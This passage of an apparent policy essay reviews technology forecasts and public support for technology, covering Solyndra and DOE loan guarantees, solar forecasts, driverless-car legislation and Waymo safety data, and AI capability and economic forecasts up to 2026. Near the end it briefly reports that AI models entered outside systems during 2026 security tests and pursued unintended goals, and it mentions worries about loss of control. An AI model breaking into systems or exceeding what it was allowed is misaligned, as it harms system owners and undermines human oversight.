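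The researchers followed every clean-energy, software and medical company that raised its first main round of venture funding in those years. More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment. Some data were missing, so the researchers had to make assumptions, for instance that first-round investors owned 12% of a company when it was sold. They treated all three sectors the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single figure.

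Returns varied sharply by type of company. Companies developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned about a sixth of what investors had put in, those combining existing hardware in new ways returned a twentieth, and energy software companies returned about three and a half times the investment. The materials group included Solyndra and two rivals, Nanosolar and MiaSolé, that used the same type of coating. Private investors had put about $1 billion into Solyndra alone, so specialists risking their own and their clients' money had made the same bet on the technology as the government. The department's particular failure was to overlook evidence that the bet was already going wrong.

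The two loss rates are not a fair comparison of officials and investors, because lenders have a claim on a failed company's assets before shareholders do, and much of the loan office's money went to power plants with guaranteed customers.

Gaddy and colleagues blame the losses on the business itself, because a new material takes a lot of capital and many years to develop and must compete on price with a cheap existing product, and because big energy companies seldom buy start-ups. Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, tested this explanation on about 149,000 American start-ups in clean energy, computing and biotechnology. They found no clear evidence that the need for capital or long development times caused the bust. Digital energy companies did no better than other energy companies, which conflicts with the earlier result for software.

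They blame weak demand and a smaller chance of enormous profits. Their main evidence comes from January 2010, when Scott Brown, a Republican, unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts. His victory made it very hard to pass a climate law like the cap-and-trade bill the House had approved the year before. Afterwards, investors became less willing to fund clean-energy start-ups relative to those in other sectors. Cheap natural gas and cheap Chinese panels were hurting the industry at about the same time, so the election may not explain the whole drop. But the result fits the loan portfolio, where all the early defaults came from borrowers without an assured buyer.

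The same study found that small early government grants helped start-ups attract venture capital, but the start-ups that did so were no more likely to succeed in the end than others with venture backing. Larger public investments at a later stage did about as well as private ones, which did badly in this sector. The two economists recommend that governments create demand first, for example by putting a price on carbon.

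### Should one failure discredit the programme?

In *The right green industrial policies*, an essay in Eco-Business, the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik calls failures "an inevitable and necessary part of a well-designed program" and cites Solyndra alongside Tesla. In his view, a government does not need to know in advance which companies will succeed, as long as it stops supporting those that fail. In *Green industrial policy* (2014), he considers the theoretical case for green industrial policies strong and says the difficulty is in carrying them out well.

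The department's handling of Solyndra only partly meets Rodrik's standard. It refused a second rescue in August 2011, two years after signing the loan guarantee, whereas Congress took six years to end the Clinch River reactor after President Carter first tried to cancel it. But the department had already agreed to let the investors be repaid before the taxpayer. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's staff, it had also provisionally approved Project Amp, a rooftop solar scheme, knowing that Solyndra, the sole supplier for the first phase, was in desperate financial trouble.

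Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, defends public support for large demonstration plants, which are built after the laboratory work but before private lenders will finance the technology. He argues for a large and varied portfolio and warns that the existing one was shrinking fast. The journal version of his assessment considers whether the Obama projects had got "Beyond the Technology Pork Barrel", a phrase in its title that refers to Cohen and Noll's book. In one respect they had, because Cohen and Noll expected local jobs to keep failing projects alive, but Solyndra, Abound and Vehicle Production Group all closed despite the jobs they provided.

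Some of the programme's critics had seen loan guarantees fail before. Montgomery (2011), in *Prepared Testimony of W. David Montgomery, Ph.D*, told a House hearing on "The Green Energy Debacle" that he had studied synthetic-fuel guarantees for Congress in 1976. The hardest question for defenders, however, is whether the loans that borrowers repaid needed guarantees. If a project has a 20-year contract and a creditworthy owner, a bank might have financed it anyway, and the guarantee only made borrowing cheaper for the owner. If no bank would finance it, more defaults are to be expected. Neither a low loss rate nor a few failures therefore proves whether the lending was useful.

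There is a fairly good case that the guarantees mattered for the large solar plants of 2009 to 2011. Banks were barely lending after the financial crisis, and no American solar-panel plant of that size existed to reassure them. The case is weaker for wind farms, which were already a familiar investment.

Solyndra's political effect was far out of proportion to its cost. Federal energy subsidies rose from $17.9 billion in the 2007 fiscal year to $37.2 billion in 2010, according to the think tank Brookings (2016). The five early defaults together cost about 2% of the 2010 total. Yet the vehicle programme made no new loans from 2011 until 2022, and the guarantee programme made very few.

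### A much larger programme

Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 raised the Loan Programs Office's lending authority to more than $400 billion. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025) found that the office had grown from 104 staff in 2020 to 412 in 2024, but that its instructions for reviewing applications were sometimes wrong, out of date or contradictory. When a project has to be innovative, reviewers check this early and do not check again before making a commitment, so the office could guarantee a technology that has since become ordinary. GAO recommended a second check before commitment. The department rejected that recommendation and accepted the other three.

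The office also had until September 2026 to lend $250 billion under a programme created in 2022 to reuse or upgrade existing energy sites. Two years before that deadline, it had made one loan under the programme, of about $1.4 billion. GAO suggested that Congress reduce the programme's lending authority. Congress instead extended the deadline to September 2028 and widened the programme's purposes. The administration now promotes it partly as a way to power AI data centres. The October 2025 rule that put the changes into effect could affect up to $250 billion of guarantees, but the department told GAO that it had prepared no cost-benefit analysis for the rule.

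In its budget request for 2027, the Department of Energy expected to commit about $36 billion under this programme in the 2026 fiscal year and $70 billion in 2027. The 2025 law provided $1 billion for the credit subsidy cost, which is less than 1% of the $106 billion total, compared with an average of 11.4% for the stimulus loans. That rate may be right if most of the borrowers are regulated utilities, which rarely default, but such companies can usually borrow without government help. If the loans are riskier, borrowers will have to pay more before signing, or the Treasury will have to cover the shortfall afterwards.

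## Solar power and driverless cars: technologies that got ahead of policy

In June 1979, less than a month before he announced his synthetic fuel plan, President Carter said the country should get a fifth of its energy from the sun by 2000. He counted wind, wood and hydroelectric dams as solar, but renewable sources still supplied only about 6% in 2000, with solar panels adding almost nothing. By then most official forecasters had become cautious about solar power, and they underestimated it for the next 20 years. Among other things, they missed the drop in panel prices that helped bankrupt Solyndra. Driverless cars also went from inflated promises to widespread doubt, then began carrying passengers in large numbers before Congress had passed a law for them.

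### Forecasts that were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every year. The table lists the solar capacity projected in the main scenario of four editions and the year the world reached each projection. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sun.

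| Edition | Solar capacity projected | Projected for | Reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW | 2030 | 2016 |
| 2012 | about 600 GW | 2035 | 2019 |
| 2015 | about 1,070 GW | 2040 | 2022 |
| 2018 | about 2,500 GW | 2040 | 2025 |

Each edition started from the latest total but assumed that yearly installations would hardly grow. The 2015 edition projected that capacity would rise from about 180 GW at the end of 2014 to 1,070 GW in 2040, an average of 34 GW a year. The world installed about 50 GW in 2015 and more than 500 GW in 2024.

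The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen if governments did no more than they had already announced. That is a fair defence of the 2009 figure, since China introduced a national subsidy for solar electricity only in 2011, but a weaker one of the later figures, because the agency kept projecting slower installation while prices kept falling. Greenpeace, which campaigned for renewable energy, published scenarios in 2010 that were much more accurate than the IEA's, though still too low for 2020.

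The blogger abhaskjha, in *What We Missed—and What We're Still Missing*, suggests that analysts in 2014 treated solar power as infrastructure, which is slow to build and depends on fuel costs, when it behaved like a manufactured product. Factories can make millions of copies of a solar panel, and manufacturers learn from each round of production. The essay offers little data on solar forecasts, but the idea fits the IEA's record.

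### The experience curve, and who paid to move along it

Energy analysts describe this effect with an experience curve, which links the cost of a product to the total quantity ever made:

Y = a × x^b

In the equation Y = ax^b, Y is the cost of one unit, a is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative output, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, or 1 − 2^b. If b is −0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the learning rate is 20%, roughly the rate for solar panels since the 1970s. After five doublings, the cost is 0.8^5 times the original, or about a third.

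A forecast that is wrong about sales will therefore also be wrong about price. A forecaster who expects only a quarter of the output that factories eventually produce misses two doublings and overestimates the cost by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). The high cost estimate then makes the low sales forecast look reasonable.

The curve does not prove that making more panels made them cheaper, because cheaper panels also sell better. *The political logics of clean energy transitions* (2018) calls the learning rate a "black box" that combines practice on the factory floor with larger plants, better designs and cheaper materials. It also objects to treating the curve as a market force that will continue by itself, since governments had by then given renewable energy more than $750 billion in economic incentives.

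Gregory Nemet's *Beyond the learning curve* (2006) found that manufacturing experience explained little of the fall in solar panel prices, and that plant size, panel efficiency and the price of silicon mattered most. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, covered 1980 to 2012, when the cost of a panel fell by about 97%. It attributed about 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, mainly because larger sales led firms to build bigger factories and spend more on research. The 60% depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe a world without those policies, but it is hard to see who would have bought so many panels at 2005 prices without them.

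Most of the buyers in those years were in Germany. A 2000 law introduced a feed-in tariff, which required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The first price was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times the wholesale price, and electricity customers paid the difference. By 2017 their surcharge for all renewable sources was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, over a fifth of the price a typical household paid for electricity.

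Chinese state banks offered panel makers tens of billions of dollars in credit around 2010, and local governments gave them cheap land and tax breaks. The manufacturers soon made far more panels than the world was buying. Prices collapsed, and Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in 2013. German manufacturers failed too, including Q-Cells in 2012. German households had subsidized demand and Chinese lenders had financed much of the factory capacity, while later buyers got cheap panels.

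The German tariff was bad industrial policy for German panel makers but greatly benefited the world. It was also an expensive way to cut German emissions, since a panel bought in 2008 cost several times as much as one bought ten years later. The strongest argument for it is that someone had to buy expensive panels before the price could fall. The 2007 American biofuel law also relied on early demand to make cellulosic ethanol cheaper, but the cost never came down. The German government had better evidence that this approach would work, because factories already made working panels and the price had been falling for decades.

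### Rules that assumed slower growth

Spain's government underestimated how quickly solar power would grow. In 2007, assuming that panels would stay expensive, it guaranteed small solar plants about 44 cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, with a target of about 0.4 GW by 2010. Developers built more than 2.5 GW in 2008 alone. The government capped new plants and later cut payments to existing ones, and foreign investors filed dozens of arbitration claims in response, many of them successful.

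Germany had a partial remedy. From 2009, the yearly cut in the price offered to new plants was larger if developers had installed more than planned. The cuts were still too small at first, and developers added over 7 GW each year from 2010 to 2012, so in 2012 the government began adjusting the price monthly.

In the United States, the rules for connecting plants to the grid fell furthest behind. Federal regulators standardised them in 2003, when a typical request came from a large gas plant, and grid operators studied requests one at a time in the order they arrived. Thousands of solar, wind and battery projects then joined the queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,600 GW waiting at the end of 2023, about twice the combined capacity of all American power plants then running. Projects completed that year had typically waited almost five years, compared with less than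 two for those completed in 2008. In 2023, regulators ordered grid operators to study requests in groups and to favour projects that were ready to build.

The queue overstates the loss because developers often file several speculative requests and build only one project. Most earlier requests were also abandoned, and only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023.

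Dong and Wiser (2013) found that home solar systems in Californian cities with the easiest permit process were priced 27 to 77 cents per watt lower than in cities with the most burdensome, a difference of $1,350 to $3,850 on a 5-kilowatt system. Panels had become a small part of the total price by then, so paperwork written for unusual building work accounted for a growing share of it.

Policy sometimes lagged because utilities resisted it. *The political logics of clean energy transitions* describes how utilities fought "net metering", which pays homes the full retail price for the solar power they send to the grid, and got the payments reduced in many places. Early subsidies drew little opposition because they cost the utilities almost nothing. Resistance grew once solar power was cheap enough to take their customers. The utilities had a reasonable point, because a home that pays no net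 bill still uses the grid, but they also had revenue to protect.

### Driverless cars by 2021

In August 2016, Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would carry most Lyft passengers within five years. In October, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors aimed to launch a service in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and said they could provide a million trips a day.

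These predictions were hype in the strict sense. The companies were testing cars on a limited set of roads, nearly always with an employee ready to take over, and had little evidence that the cars could drive themselves across whole cities by those dates. Several were also trying to attract investors.

Congress responded quickly. Federal safety standards assumed that every car had a human driver, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could exempt no more than 2,500 cars a year per manufacturer from them. The SELF DRIVE Act would have raised the limit to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third. It would also have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, which is known as pre-emption because federal law blocks state law. The House passed the bill in September 2017 without a recorded vote. A Senate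 committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the next month.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee behind the wheel was watching a video. Several Democratic senators were already holding up the Senate bill, partly because it did not stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. Supporters failed to attach it to a spending bill that December, and neither bill became law.

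The industry then had setbacks of its own. Uber handed its driverless unit to another company in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless company, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Shareholders bore these losses. Unlike with synthetic fuel or cellulosic ethanol, the federal government had signed no guarantees and set no quotas.

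In hindsight the sequence looks like Gartner's curve, because Waymo kept expanding. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Eight years after the Jaguar deal, that was about a fourteenth of the million trips a day (seven million a week) it had advertised.

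### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven through June 2026 with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death. It was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

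The largest adjustment in the comparison accounts for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The data cannot show whether Waymo also reduces deaths, because at the national average of about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance.

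Outside researchers reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though there were few crashes there. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company discloses its driverless mileage.

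Driverless cars have had serious faults despite their low crash rates. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct software that had let some of them pass stopped school buses. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two more recalls in November 2026, one of them with no fix yet available.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble on freeways, and the company's safety comparison uses human crash rates from ordinary streets only. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and citing similar incidents in May, according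 to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, the second such halt of 2026. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault, and its cars still run on city streets.

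### Did the failed bills cost lives?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two advocates of light regulation, argue in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) that driverless cars got ahead of policy. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the proposed driverless-car bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but say that earlier and wider use of the cars would have prevented many. They blame unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups for the delay. One safety group warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) accuses the lawyers of protecting their income from crashes.

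This bootleggers-and-Baptists argument applies to both sides. Lawyers who sue over crashes sided with campaigners who feared for pedestrians, and carmakers who wanted freedom from state rules sided with people who wanted fewer road deaths.

The claim that the bills would have saved "many" lives by now is probably an exaggeration. If they had led to ten times as many driverless miles by mid-2026, or about 2.7 billion, even perfect cars would have saved only about 34 people, because human drivers have about 34 deaths over that distance. The bills might not have increased mileage nearly that much, since the main obstacle was that the cars were not ready. Waymo's cars had steering wheels and needed no federal exemption, and Arizona and California already allowed them.

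Regulatory delay probably did hurt one design, Cruise's Origin, which had no steering wheel or pedals. General Motors asked for an exemption in 2022, was still waiting two years later, and then shelved the vehicle, citing uncertainty over regulation. Delay will also do more harm from now on. If driverless cars drove a tenth of American miles and prevented 80% of the deaths that would otherwise occur on those miles, they would save about 3,200 people a year.

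Others think it was fortunate that the bills failed, because they were premature. In 2018 nobody had enough driverless mileage to know what a good safety standard would require, yet the bills would have restricted the states before NHTSA had written one. Frazier and Thierer answer that states would have kept their authority over road safety. The bills did leave traffic law and licensing to the states, but California's permits depend partly on how well the cars perform, and courts would have had to decide whether the bills allowed such permits. Without those permits, California might have been unable to stop Cruise in 2023 or to take Waymo off the freeways within a week.

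On balance, the country lost little by rejecting those bills, but it lost more by passing nothing in their place. A short law requiring every company to report its crashes and driverless miles would have given officials evidence about companies other than Waymo, which the insurance institute says they still lack. It would have done so without locking in any vehicle design or stopping states from making their own rules.

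### The third attempt

After a 2021 version failed too, Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would set safety standards, override state laws and allow cars without manual controls (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A trade group that includes Waymo supported it, and unions opposed it. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

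The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. The full committee then voted 48 to 1 for a broader car bill that had no major provisions on driverless cars, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June. The committee in charge of highways put a section on driverless vehicles, mainly commercial ones, into its own bill. In mid-July its chairman said the House would not take up that bill until after the August recess, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves*. Congress had still not passed a law for driverless cars nearly nine years after the House first voted.

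Regulators have begun to act on driverless cars. The US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. It is also working on rules for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A House bill, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), would set national standards to keep the cars out of the way of emergency crews.

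### Wrong about when, wrong about how much

The American futurist Roy Amara is credited with the remark that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Solar power and driverless cars fit this pattern, but synthetic fuel and cellulosic ethanol missed their deadlines and never recovered. A missed deadline is therefore poor evidence of whether a technology will eventually succeed. Congress treated the missed deadlines of 2021 as a reason not to act on driverless cars, and the cars arrived in the meantime.

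Officials can protect themselves from wrong forecasts by tying a rule to something they can measure as it happens. Germany lowered its solar price as installations rose, and California's permit depends on how the cars behave. Spain's 25-year price and the limit of 2,500 exempt cars relied on guesses about how fast a technology would spread. A compute threshold, which determines whether a safety law covers an AI model by the amount of calculation used to train it, relies on a similar guess.

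## What was promised of AI and what arrived, 2022 to 2026

Officials rely on forecasts of what AI will do when they set a compute threshold or decide how much public money AI deserves. Many such forecasts have been made since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts of what AI models would be able to do have held up much better than forecasts of what they would earn. Warnings of harm have a mixed record.

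Whether a forecast was hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on whether it came true. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one software company that had adopted AI eagerly, about 90% of code changes were labelled "AI-written" by the spring of 2026. Amodei was right about the direction but at least half a year early. He had good evidence that the models were improving but little evidence for the date.

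### How long a task AI can finish

The most quoted measure of AI capability comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task six times. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. That length is the model's time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

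p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

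Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if this continued and carried over to real work, within five years AI would do many software tasks that take a person a month. The table compares later measurements with the horizons expected if they had doubled every seven months from February 2025. The first four measurements come from METR's January update (2026), and the last from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

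| Model | Released | Measured horizon | With a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 8 hours |

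The 2025 forecast was therefore too cautious. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The individual figures are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to about 12. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its set that were eight hours or longer. By May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It later added longer tasks, so the last row of the table comes from a different test than the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's rerun of the analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

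A bigger doubt concerns the work that METR's tasks leave out. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, which makes them the easiest kind of work for developers to train models to do. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know a project's history. Its November update added tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

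In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such charts with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He extrapolated from another index of capability to estimate that the best model of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times the figure he took from OpenAI's data, which works out at about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the gap was 33 times. Part of the gap reflects the requests staff make, which are often vague and may sometimes be impossible for anyone to fulfil. Even so, the chart is a poor guide to when AI will replace office staff, although The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives changing strategy because of it.

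### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Mathematics gives a cleaner test because the answers are right or wrong. The research group Epoch AI runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest section, Tier 4, has about 50 research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the section opened in July 2025. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% later that year. In the spring of 2026, traders on a small prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gave a 4% chance that any model would reach 90% by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September.

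OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which is a clear conflict of interest. That access cannot explain the result, because a model that had memorised all 28 and could solve nothing else would have scored only 58%.

Sceptics had made similar mistakes for years. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the field gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In June 2024 the head of equity research at Goldman Sachs said the technology was not designed to solve complex problems.

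Optimistic forecasts were also wrong, usually by months. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on the tasks METR used then, and models passed eight hours in early 2026.

Companies also choose which scores to announce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, as 99.9%. OpenAI got that score with an adapter built for its own models. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company, the model scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). That was still a very good score, but an official who read only the announcement would have thought the benchmark had been solved.

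### More code, fewer products

Programmers adopted AI early, so its economic effect should appear first in software. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of pull requests each of them completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

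To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with practice. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The added changes were larger than before, so staff had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

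However, each reviewer handled twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of AI tools wrote 17 times as many lines of code, saved 180% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately,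 but total use of new apps did not rise.

The three economists explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is:

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is the output of a stage, X is the code that reaches that stage, and H is human effort. The exponent −3 follows from their estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. If AI raises X to 2.8 and people review no faster, Y rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would not raise it past 1.26.

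That ceiling lasts only as long as people do the reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews soon covered more changes than human ones. The GitHub study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the gain.

Earlier studies found smaller gains or none. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up, as Dubach recounts in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. The tools and the results improved greatly afterwards, but a 30% rise in releases, in the industry best suited to AI, is still far less than was promised. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey,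 which sells advice on using AI, estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy.

### Is there a bubble?

Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024), thought investors had begun to lose faith. Among their evidence was a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, was on course to sell about $150 billion of them a year. Cahn doubled that to cover buildings, power and other costs, and doubled it again because the companies that rent out the computing power need a profit margin of about half:

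$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Customers would have to pay that much for AI to justify one year's spending, and they were paying a small fraction of it.

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested about $400 billion in 2025 and early in 2026 planned about $650 billion for the year, most of it for AI. Recovering $650 billion at a 50% profit margin would take $1.3 trillion in revenue, or $260 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $35 billion a year. This comparison overstates the gap, since the four companies also use their data centres for advertising and ordinary cloud services. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from about $1 billion to $14 billion in little more than a year. The investment pays off only if growth like that continues for several years and spreads to other sellers.

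Shareholders are betting that AI will deliver what was promised. After Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026, the largest on record, the Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The deflation that Widder and Hicks described did not happen. They also warned that businesses would rebuild their systems around AI before anyone knew whether it worked well, and then find AI hard to remove. This problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, applies whether or not share prices fall.

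Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that favours open markets, wrote in October 2025 that the industry was "at or near a peak" and would decline over four or five years. He was wrong about the peak. He also wrote that newer models were bringing diminishing returns, which the results of 2026 contradict. His forecast of a slow bust cannot be proved wrong before about 2029. He expected the surplus data centres to serve users cheaply in the end, as the surplus fibre-optic cable of the 1990s did. The internet boom showed that investors can lose fortunes on a technology that later succeeds, so a fall in AI shares would be little evidence of what the models can do. It would matter to taxpayers mainly if governments had agreed to cover the losses.

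### Which warnings came true

Critics warned for years that AI would help people break into computers and that models would pursue goals in ways their makers had not intended. Both warnings came true in 2026, when models from several companies entered outside systems during security tests. Warnings about fraud with cloned faces and voices had come true by 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

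Other predictions have not come true. Many people expected fabricated videos to swamp the 2024 elections, but Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. There is no publicly known attack using a germ that AI helped to make. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, partly for fear of losing control of civilisation. Laboratories went on to train far more powerful models. The loss of control has not happened, but this is only partly reassuring, because the letter set no date for it and the risk may grow as models become more powerful.

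AI companies have issued many of these warnings about their own products, and calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the industry, made this case in an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They blamed the 2026 break-ins on poor security, argued that talk of "runaway" models lets a company shift responsibility to its product, and thought the year's mathematical results were less original than they looked. They are right about responsibility. But lax security only gave the models the chance to break in, and they still needed the skill to do it. The point about mathematics now looks weaker, because AI proved several famous conjectures that autumn.

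### Normal technology, or something faster

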